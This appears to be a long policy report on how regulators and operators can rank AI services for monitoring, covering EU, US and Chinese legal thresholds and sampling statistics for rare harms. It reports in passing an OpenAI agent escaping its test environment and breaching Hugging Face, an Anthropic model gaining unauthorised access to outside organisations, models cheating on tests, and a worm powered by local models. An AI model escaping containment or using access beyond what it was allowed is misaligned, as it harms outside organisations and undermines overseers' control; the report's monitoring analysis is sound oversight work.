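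Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Therefore, when an endpoint replaces one model with a similar one, last month's measured rates are a strong starting point, and tests are most useful for showing which rates are about to change. A new endpoint has no such rates. Outsiders can run a similar simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but its estimates are off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. The ChatGPT results exclude business accounts and API traffic, so they may not apply to a bank's customer-service bot.

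Simulation is unlikely to reveal the rarest failures. A catastrophic reply that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For such harms, an analyst has to use the model's capabilities and what its tools allow it to do as proxies.

### Matching proxies to harms

Proxies can disagree because they measure different things. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so it is a priority when monitoring for cyberattacks, but its low cheating rate makes it a lower priority when monitoring for accidents by agents. A companion app with no tools could still be dangerous to the teenagers who use it. Anthropic supplied most of the public incidents in METR's list, yet its newest models cheat less than most of their competitors. Averaging the proxies into one score would hide these differences, so the inventory should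 keep a separate column for each.

The ratings in this table are judgements about how useful each proxy is for each harm. None of the proxies is good for fraud and fake images, where criminals choose the tools and the victims usually don't use them. The last column gives a proxy that could easily indicate the opposite of the actual risk.

| Proxy | Self-harm and dependency | Fraud and fake images | Weapons and major cyberattacks | Damage by agents | Unfair decisions | Can disagree with |
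|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Complaints, when a small image model does widespread harm |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Behavioural tests, when a powerful model rarely cheats |
| Tool access and autonomy | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Field of use, when a loan-scoring model has no tools |
| Field of use | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Training compute, when a small model makes medical decisions |
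| Share of vulnerable users | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Tool access, when a companion app for teenagers can only talk |
| Past violations and complaints | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Behavioural tests, when a careful company publishes its failures |
| Behavioural safety tests | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Each other, when a model resists cheating but not prompt injection |

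## Applying the criteria that laws already use

Several laws already single out some AI services for closer oversight. An endpoint's legal status determines what its operator has to disclose and which authority can demand an answer. Some of these laws apply to a model wherever it runs, while others apply to a website, a product or a company. This table gives the main tests:

| Law | Test | What it applies to | Who decides |
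|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or a decision by the Commission | A general-purpose model | The developer notifies the Commission, which can also designate models itself |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | An online platform or search engine | The Commission, using numbers that the service declares |
| EU Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance | Five risk factors, with no threshold | A product | National authorities |
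| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties reserved for companies with revenue above $500 million | A model's developer | Mainly the developer |
| China's draft rules on companion chatbots | 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users | A companion service | The operator, which reports to a provincial regulator |

### Training compute in the EU AI Act

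Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these capabilities are difficult to measure, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The Commission has to update this threshold as chips and algorithms improve, but it was still 10²⁵ in the version of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Commission's *Article 51*.

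Outsiders can often estimate the compute used to train an open model. The usual method is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters that process each token and by the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption applies. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the presumption's threshold, even though V3 ran DeepSeek's chat app when it became popular around the world in early 2025.

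A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Otherwise, the developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains.

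Much of this depends on developers being honest about their own models. In November 2026, three civil society groups and several researchers complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

### Business users, and whether reach alone should be enough

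The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the four that describe how the developer built the model:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute, or a stand-in such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output

Another criterion covers the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The remaining two, which Röttger and colleagues quote, are the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU market through its reach. The seven criteria don't include recorded harm, the age of the users or the kind of decision the model supports.

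The law presumes that a model has a high market impact once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This threshold can give odd results. The model in the earlier example has more than a million users, but it would fall short even if all 7,000 users on its API and cloud platform were European businesses. A model that 12,000 small shops in the EU use to answer their email would qualify. The Commission could still consider the first model's 940,000 registered end-users, but the law sets no threshold for them. Meeting the business-user threshold doesn't automatically put a model on the list, because the Commission still has to decide.

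The Act is unclear on whether wide use should be enough for designation. Recital 111 describes a model as presenting systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which seems to exclude a popular model with ordinary capabilities. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, so the view that wide use is not enough has the firmer legal basis. Article 51 leaves some room for the opposite view, since it allows the Commission to designate a model for its "impact".

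Röttger and colleagues think the law allows the Commission to consider a model's reach, and propose it as one criterion among others. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that argues against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up may change few minds in any one town, but it could influence public opinion if millions of people use it, even if the model isn't especially capable. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, and they expect harms from reach to be less severe than harms from dangerous capabilities. But they think harms from reach are almost certainly happening already, through ordinary use rather than deliberate misuse.

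They also give the case against. More companies would face compliance costs, and the law might focus less on the most dangerous models. The regulator would need experts on social effects as well as security, and some governments would regard rules about bias as political. Some of the existing duties also fit poorly. In the draft code of practice that Röttger and colleagues examined, all four of the main systemic risks concerned advanced capabilities, and protecting a model's parameters from theft does nothing about its political bias. Other duties are more flexible. For example, a developer could include tests for bias in its risk reports.

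Röttger and colleagues don't choose between these arguments. The objections are persuasive against imposing every duty on every popular model, but much weaker against requiring only user counts and incident reports, which take less work to produce and would be useful for any widely used model. The dispute probably has little practical effect for the biggest chat apps, because their newest models are almost certainly above the compute threshold. It matters most for efficient models with many users, as V3 was. Counting users would not help with a model that a few engineers use to run a power grid, and Röttger and colleagues deliberately left such critical uses out of their definition of reach.

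### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT's search function

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services rather than models. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the strictest duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, elections and public security.

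The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, about 3.5 times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's European users. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that, in principle, lets people search all websites. ChatGPT can do this, but it can also answer without searching, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service".

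It is not yet clear whether the new duties cover replies that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. If a teenager asks for a clinic's opening hours, ChatGPT would probably search for them, so the duties would clearly apply to that answer. If the same teenager writes the next night that life isn't worth living, ChatGPT might reply without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which covered the social network but not the messaging service.

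OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway. The DSA requires a designated service to examine risks from its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. They add that the design of the underlying model affects search results, so a risk assessment of search should cover how OpenAI trains the model and how ChatGPT chooses its sources. The Commission will have to settle the question as it supervises the company. Until then, an inventory should list ChatGPT with and without search in separate rows.

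Designation will also let approved researchers request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risk. It will give other researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

Character.AI falls below the threshold. At the end of 2025, it would have reached it only if all its users worldwide lived in the EU. Even with enough users, a companion app might not count as a platform or a search engine. The designation also doesn't cover OpenAI's API or the products that other companies build on it.

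### Choosing products to check under EU market surveillance law

National authorities supervise most of the AI products that are too small for the DSA. In 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for some AI systems. These include systems whose provider also developed the underlying model (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*) and systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). There are exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, border control and banking. The new division of work has applied since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

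In the earlier example, the AI Office would supervise the chat app, because the developer made both the app and the model. A national authority would still supervise the homework helper, because the tutoring company built it on somebody else's model.

National authorities choose what to check under Regulation 2019/1020, which also covers ordinary goods such as toys and electrical appliances. Its fourth chapter, *Organisation, Activities and Obligations of Market Surveillance Authorities*, requires them to prioritise their resources and follow a risk-based approach. Article 11 lists five factors:

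- possible hazards and breaches of the rules associated with the product, and how often they occur on the market where that is known
- the activities that the company controls
- the company's past record of breaking the rules
- risk profiles drawn up by the authorities that check goods entering the EU, where relevant
- complaints from consumers, and information from other authorities, companies, the media and other sources

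These factors are closer to expected harm than the AI Act's compute threshold, because they include actual problems as well as the product's potential for harm. An authority using them would quickly turn to an app that undresses people in photographs if its operator had broken the rules before and victims were complaining. It could easily miss a hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants, because the tool's maker may have a clean record and rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain. The authority would have to identify that hazard itself.

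The regulation assigns no weights to the factors, so two authorities could apply them to the same products and choose differently. An authority that relied mainly on complaints would repeat the reporting bias described earlier. National strategies can partly correct for this, since they must take account of market trends and the risks of emerging technologies.

### How the AI Office chose whom to question first

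The first formal requests for information, in August 2026, give some evidence of how a regulator sets priorities in practice. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents from any provider of a general-purpose model to check its compliance, but sets no criteria for choosing among providers. The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance, and the European Commission writes that the office may use its formal powers if those talks are not enough.

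In an interview with the news site Euractiv, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, partly explained why the Commission questioned only some developers of the most advanced models about security, the access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. She said the Commission had already been in close contact with the others. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that the Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal requests.

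The Commission did not publish the list of recipients, according to Kurs' *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the reported recipients of the security questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about the duties that status brings.

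Missing information therefore seems to have been an important reason for a request. In March 2026 an AI Office official had already complained that larger companies hesitated to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The choice of subjects also fits the forecast in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) that the office would begin with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security.

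Incidents probably influenced the choice as well. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned two summer events. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In October, Virkkunen described these requests in much the same terms as the August ones, so they may be the same. According to Uuk, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

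It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these events, since they happened during testing rather than in a product customers were using. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes them as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape a test environment.

No public account of the selection mentions user numbers or an estimate of harm. That may be reasonable for a new regulator, which can't estimate harm until it has the basic documents. It also had few people to read them. But the choice of recipients is poor evidence of which services are dangerous, because a company that received no formal request may have a good safety record or may have answered the Commission's earlier questions.

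### Compute and revenue tests in California and New York

California's SB 53 sets a higher compute threshold than the EU does and adds a test of company size. It applies to developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

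New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 also required training to cost more than $100 million, but amendments aligned the law with California's revenue test. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York also formally designates the institutions that develop frontier models, and that the law created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. In California, developers work out for themselves whether they qualify.

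These laws apply to OpenAI and so indirectly cover ChatGPT. They do not treat Llama 3.1 as a frontier model, because it was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American threshold, though above the European one. The tutoring company in the example has never trained a model, so neither law applies to it, even if its service harms pupils.

The revenue test spares start-ups the cost of the full set of duties, but revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A company with $100 million in revenue and heavy investment could train a model as capable as a larger rival's. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, because that duty applies to frontier developers regardless of revenue. LawAI lists Illinois's SB 315 as a third state law with such a duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American and international rules and found that they largely agree on what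 developers should do but differ on what to govern.

### User thresholds for companion chatbots in China

China has proposed criteria that combine a type of use with a number of users. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, an operator must assess the service's safety and send the results to its provincial regulator when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Launching such a service, or changing it substantially, also requires an assessment. These numbers come from the draft, so anyone applying them should check the final text.

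The monthly threshold is 1/450 of the DSA's, in a country with about three times as many people as the EU. A companion app such as MiniMax's Xingye would easily exceed it. A homework helper that answers questions without imitating a person would fall outside the rules, even if some pupils used it to talk about their problems.

For companion apps, a low user threshold that applies only to that type of service is better than a threshold based on users alone. The low number is practical because it covers only services with a known hazard, so the regulator doesn't have to assess every popular translation tool to find them. The boundary is hard to draw, though, because people can become emotionally attached to a general assistant that nobody marketed as a companion.

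### What frontier thresholds leave out

Matias and Zhang published their criticism of frontier thresholds in October 2026, in response to the RAISE Act. They argue that rules based on compute can't account for AI agents, and that better criteria would include autonomy, tool use and the setting in which an operator deploys the model. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what happens to it after release.

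Matias and Zhang's most worrying example is a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released something similar, no frontier developer would see the traffic, and a law that covers only frontier developers would not require anyone to report it. Matias and Zhang also mention Muse, Meta's system for agents, which gained more than four million users soon after its release in September. Muse is weaker evidence for their argument because Meta may already have duties under both state laws. Its revenue is far above $500 million, so it has those duties if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

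Annex XIII of the EU AI Act already covers autonomy and tools, so a law can include the criteria that Matias and Zhang recommend. But the Commission has to apply these criteria to a model as a whole, and the same model may have no tools in one product and full control of a computer in another. The criteria would be more informative if applied to individual endpoints.

The main arguments for narrow coverage concern severity and practicality. The worst conceivable harms are most likely to come from the most capable models, which only a few companies make. A small office can question ten companies in detail but could not do the same for everyone who runs an agent. Developers also know their training compute in advance, whereas a test based on tools or setting depends on what customers do later. The objections Röttger and colleagues raise about cost and loss of focus would also apply to small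 open models, and a duty to report achieves little when nobody knows who runs the server.

These arguments justify limiting the expensive duties, such as safety frameworks and outside audits, to a few companies, but not ignoring incidents elsewhere. Matias and Zhang propose making reporting cheaper, which would bring in evidence about small models and agents without requiring hobbyists to write safety frameworks. They also warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and that no agreed standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents. Wider coverage would therefore produce more reports, but they might not be comparable.

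### Recording legal coverage in the inventory

Legal status should have its own columns in the inventory, separate from the proxies for harm. For each law, the analyst can record whether it applies, which authority can demand information and when someone last checked. User counts, revenue and models change, so an endpoint can move in or out of coverage without becoming more or less dangerous.

Suppose the model in the earlier example took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Under the AI Act, the developer would have systemic-risk duties for the model on all four endpoints. Neither the DSA's strictest duties nor the frontier rules in California and New York would apply to any of them. None of these thresholds would add duties specific to the homework helper, the only one of the four made for children. The AI Office could ask the developer about incidents there, but the developer can't tell one pupil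 from another. The national authority would have to ask the tutoring company, and it would first need a reason to single out that company from everything on the market.

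## Ranking endpoints and dividing the monitoring effort

An authority can use an estimate of expected harm to justify monitoring a service like the homework helper more closely. For each endpoint in the inventory, the analyst multiplies exposure, harm rate and severity weight, then ranks the endpoints by the result and decides how much monitoring each should get. But people can reasonably dispute the severity weights, and some of the worst harms are so rare that reviewers would hardly ever see one.

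### A worked ranking

The five endpoints in this example and their figures are invented. A "use" is one conversation, one edited image or one agent task. The typical harm is a small financial loss at A and E, a reply that worsens a teenager's distress at B, an embarrassing fake picture at C and a deleted company database at D.

| Endpoint | Uses a month | Harm rate | Harmful events | Severity weight | Expected harm |
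|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, general chatbot | 500 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| B, companion app for teenagers | 20 million | 1 in 5,000 | 4,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| C, image editor | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| D, coding agent | 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |
| E, small host of open models | 1 million | Unknown, between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 | 1 to 10,000 |

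Endpoint A has 94% of the uses but ranks last among the four endpoints with known harm rates. A regulator that divided its monitoring effort by usage would spend nearly all of it on the least harmful of these endpoints.

C ranks first because it produces so many harmful events, although each one has a low weight. The weight of 0.2 is meant for pictures that are only embarrassing. If the pictures were sexual images of real people, like those Grok made, most people would want a much higher weight, and C's lead would grow.

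### How far the order depends on judgement

D's place depends almost entirely on its severity weight. With 20 harmful events a month, its expected harm is 20 times whatever weight the analyst chooses:

| Weight for a deleted database | D's expected harm | D's place among A to D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | Fourth |
| 500 | 10,000 | Third |
| 700 | 14,000 | Second |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | First |

D overtakes A at a weight of 250, B at 600 and C at 1,000. Two careful people could easily disagree by more than a factor of four about how bad it is to lose a company's database, enough to move D from last place to first. By comparison, the statistical uncertainty is small. If the estimate of 20 came from a complete count of one month's events, chance variation would put the long-run average between about 12 and 31.

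An analyst should therefore publish these crossover points alongside the ranking. Officials may not know whether to give a deleted database a weight of 500 or 800, but they can probably say whether it is worse than 1,000 small losses.

Nobody knows E's harm rate, so any estimate of its expected harm depends on how likely we assume each rate in the range to be. Treating every rate as equally likely gives about 5,000, while treating each tenfold step as equally likely gives about 1,100. There is no evidence for either assumption, so the inventory should show the whole range. A single figure would hide the possibility that E is as harmful as D.

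### Dividing 10,000 human reviews

Suppose the monitoring team can read 10,000 uses a month. If it wants the most precise estimate of total harm across all five endpoints, the standard method is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply it to the evaluation of AI models. With severity weights added, the formula is:

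reviews for an endpoint = total reviews × (uses × weight × standard deviation) ÷ (sum of that product over all endpoints)

The standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies from one use to the next. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with rate p, it is √(p × (1 − p)). This table works out the allocation, using the upper end of the range for E:

| Endpoint | Uses × weight | Standard deviation | Share of reviews | Reviews | Harmful events the reviewers should expect to find |
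|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 million | 0.0032 | 27% | 2,684 | 0.03 |
| B | 60 million | 0.0141 | 14% | 1,440 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 million | 0.0995 | 3% | 338 | 3.4 |
| D | 1,000 million | 0.0032 | 54% | 5,369 | 0.05 |
| E | 1 million | 0.0995 | 2% | 169 | 1.7 |

D gets more than half of the reviews because each harmful event there is weighted so heavily. C has the highest expected harm but gets only 3% of the reviews, because its harmful events are common enough for a few hundred reviews to give a rough estimate of their rate.

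But there is only about a 5% chance that 5,369 randomly chosen tasks from D would include even one harmful event, so in most months the team would estimate D's harm at zero. In a month when reviewers did find one, they would scale it up to all 2 million tasks and estimate D's expected harm at about 186,000, when the true figure is 10,000.

The estimate of total harm is no better. Its standard error, which measures how far it typically falls from the truth, would be about 59,000, more than the true total of 57,000. Other ways of dividing the reviews would be even worse. The standard error would be about 81,000 if each endpoint got 2,000 reviews, and about 519,000 if the team divided the reviews in proportion to number of uses.

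The gains from Neyman allocation are usually smaller than in this example, where the weights and harm rates differ by factors of thousands. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports an experiment that estimated a model's accuracy on exam questions. The squared error was 83.7% of that of simple random sampling with an approximate Neyman allocation and 91.4% with an allocation based only on group size. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that varying the sampling rate between groups cut the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%.

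To account for cost as well, Morikawa and colleagues say the analyst should divide each endpoint's product by the square root of the cost of one review. If an agent's log takes four times as long to read as a chat, D's share of the reviews falls from 54% to 37%, though those reviews would still take about 70% of the reviewers' time.

More seriously, nobody knows the standard deviations in advance. Analysts usually estimate them from a small pilot sample, but a pilot of 50 tasks at D would almost certainly contain no harmful events. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would give D no further reviews. Morikawa and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five groups whose error rates ran from 2% to 35%. When the allocation relied on a small pilot, the squared error was between 4 and 38 times that of the ideal allocation. With an equal split, it was never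 more than 1.5 times the ideal, so a team with little data would do better to split its reviews equally than to use the formula.

Morikawa and colleagues' method accounts for uncertainty in the pilot and came within about 15% of the ideal. They still recommend a minimum quota for every group, because an allocation that minimises overall error can give too little monitoring to small groups that matter for safety.

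### Why random review misses rare harm

The 3 ÷ n rule of thumb for endpoints with no recorded harm is called the rule of three. It works because, if the true rate is p, the chance that n random reviews contain no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. The same rule gives the number of clean reviews needed to rule out a particular harm rate with 95% confidence:

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed |
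|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 at D would take all 10,000 monthly reviews for two and a half years, and the operator would probably replace the model several times before the reviewers finished. If reviewers found no harm in a month of 5,369 reviews, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,800, so D's rate could still be more than 50 times what the analyst believed. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it. If they miss half of the harmful events, they need twice as many reviews to rule out the same rate.

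Drug regulators require the same calculation when a side effect has not appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Their guidance advises against estimating a side effect's frequency from voluntary reports. The required calculation can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The limit of 1 in 1,800 for D can mislead in the same way if an analyst mistakes it for an estimate. Meta, which reviews samples of content to measure how often people see material that breaks its rules, also gives only an upper limit for the rarest violations.

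In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests of AI models. Kaur finds that current collections of test prompts are large enough for common harms but too small by several orders of magnitude for rare catastrophic ones. A clean result can also be stronger evidence than a single failure when a harm is common, but it is weaker when the harm is rare. Suppose a team can't decide whether D's harm rate is 1 in 100,000 or half that. By Kaur's formula, a clean sample of 5,369 tasks would change the odds by less than 3%, whereas one harmful event would nearly double the odds in favour of the higher rate.

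One way around the problem is to count something more common than harm. Kaur points out that the measured rate depends on the scoring rule, so a stricter rule that also counts borderline cases makes a rare category common enough to test. At D, reviewers could count every task in which the agent tried to delete data without permission, even if a backup or an access control prevented any loss. If these near misses happened once in 1,000 tasks, reviewers should find about three in 3,000 reviews. The team would then have to assume that near misses and harm rise and fall together, which may not be true if the operator changes its backups.

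### Screening before human review

For rare harms, software has to search all of the traffic before people read any of it. Suppose each endpoint runs a filter that catches 90% of harmful uses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| Endpoint | Flags a month | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A | 504,000 | 0.9% |
| B | 23,600 | 15% |
| C | 99,900 | 90% |
| D | 2,018 | 0.9% |
| E | 1,001 to 9,990 | 0.1% to 90% |

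At D, people could read all 2,018 flagged tasks and find about 18 of the 20 harmful events, using less than half the reviews that the Neyman allocation gave D. A has too many flags to read them all, but a random 3,000 of them should contain about 27 harmful conversations. If the filter works as well at E as elsewhere, about 1,000 flags there would suggest that E's harm rate is near the bottom of its range, and nearly 10,000 would suggest that it is near the top.

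A more sensitive filter would catch more harm but raise more false alarms. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists this trade-off among the main challenges of monitoring advanced models, along with the risk that developers would have more data than they could handle. The best setting differs between endpoints. At D, the operator could accept twice as many false alarms and still review every flag.

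Counting flags is a poor way to measure a very low harm rate. In principle, an analyst can correct the count with a formula that Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use for automated judges of AI output:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

But a tiny error in the false-alarm rate can cause a large error in the result. If the filter at D wrongly flagged 0.101% of harmless tasks and the analyst assumed 0.1%, the formula would give a harm rate of 2.1 in 100,000, about twice the true rate.

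Choi and colleagues tested how well language models could judge other models' answers to exam questions, which is an easier task because wrong answers are common. People have to label some answers to measure the judge's errors. Using a judge would have taken fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions, and in none of the 56 on questions with images. Even these figures assume ideal conditions. Judges with high overall accuracy were not always useful, and accuracy would be an even worse guide at D, where a judge that approved every task would be right 99.999% of the time. However, a judge that is too inaccurate to measure a harm rate may still be good at choosing what people should read.

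Social media companies have worked on similar problems. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy, using machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it. A targeted sample can still give a fair estimate of the overall rate if the team knows each item's chance of selection and weights the item by the inverse of that chance, so that an item with a 1 in 10 chance counts as 10 items.

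The team also needs to know how much the filter misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes sampling separately from different groups of content, since a simple random sample large enough to measure this could be too great a burden on companies. Sampling would still fail at D, where the filter misses about two harmful tasks among nearly 2 million unflagged ones. Planting known examples of harm in D's traffic and counting how many the filter catches would work better. If it caught all of 300 planted examples, the rule of three would put its miss rate for that kind of example below 1%.

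### Turning the ranking into priority tiers

A priority tier is a group of endpoints that receive the same level of monitoring. Tiers make more sense than exact ranks because the estimates are rough. B's expected harm is only 20% higher than D's, so a small error in either harm rate could reverse their order.

The table below is one possible design, with all 10,000 human reviews divided among four tiers. The review times and test intervals are suggestions.

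| Tier | Endpoints | Automated screening | Human reviews a month | Outside testing | Complaint channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | B, C and D | Every use | 3,000 at B, 500 at C and 2,500 at D, including all of D's flags | Every three months and before major changes | Staff read every complaint within a day |
| Standard | A | Every use | 3,000, chosen at random from the flags | Once a year and after a change of model | Staff read serious complaints within a day and a sample of the rest |
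| Provisional | E | Every use, if the operator can run a filter | 600, chosen at random from all uses | Once, on entry | Staff read every complaint within a week |
| Basic | Endpoints with low expected harm | The operator's own filter | 400 across the whole tier | Only if complaints rise | Software counts complaints and staff look into increases |

If the team drew 2,500 of B's reviews and all of C's from the flags, it would find about 880 harmful events a month across the top and standard tiers, about half of them from C. The original random sample would find about five. These figures depend on the invented filter. After a month or two, further reviews at C would add little, because the operator would already know that the image editor regularly causes harm. The operator should then spend the money on fixing the feature.

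Complaint channels need to suit the people who suffer the harm. D's customers will notice if a database disappears and have good reason to complain. At C, the victims are the people in the pictures, who may not have accounts, so anyone should be able to complain without logging in. B's operator should make it easy for parents and teachers to write in, because a distressed teenager may not recognise that the app has made things worse.

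Outside testing is most valuable where random review is weakest. Kaur describes a hypothetical test that provokes harm from an unsafe system 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One run without harm would reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts to provide as much evidence. At a rate as low as D's, it would take about 440,000. A test that provoked harm from safe and unsafe systems equally often would be worthless, however high the rate. Outside tests also show whether D has a weakness, not how often customers run into it, so they can't replace the estimate of its harm rate.

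One company could run this programme only if it operated all five endpoints. A regulator would more likely assign the tiers, set the minimum amount of work for each and require the operators to do it. The regulator would also need to check whether operators find more harm with the extra monitoring, since they could meet a quota of reviews by reading carelessly.

### A minimum sample when the harm rate is unknown

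Neyman allocation gives E too few reviews at either end of its harm-rate range. E gets 169 reviews if the analyst assumes the highest rate, but only two if the analyst assumes the lowest. Even if the highest rate is correct, there is an 18% chance that 169 reviews would find no harm.

The minimum sample should be large enough to change a decision. E would rank below A if its harm rate were under 1 in 200, and by the rule of three, showing that takes 600 clean reviews. The provisional tier therefore gives E 600 reviews a month. After five clean months, the 3,000 reviews would put E's harm rate below 1 in 1,000 and its expected harm below 1,000. E could then move to the basic tier. The count should start again if the operator changes the model or adds an important feature. If reviewers find a harmful event, E needs a larger sample immediately.

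Since 2013, European regulators have monitored some medicines more closely than others. The leaflet for a drug under "additional monitoring" carries a black triangle and asks patients to report side effects. The Danish Medicines Agency explains that regulators choose these drugs because less is known about them, and that the triangle does not mean a drug is unsafe. Clinical trials are too small and short to find every side effect. According to MHRA's *Black Triangle Scheme*, some of the less common ones may appear only after many people have used the drug for a long time.

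The scheme covers new active substances, new biological medicines, drugs with conditional approval and drugs whose makers must do a further safety study. Drugs that qualify only as new substances or new biological medicines normally leave the list after five years. In July 2026, eight drugs joined the list and five left it after five years, according to the European Medicines Agency's *List of medicines under additional monitoring*.

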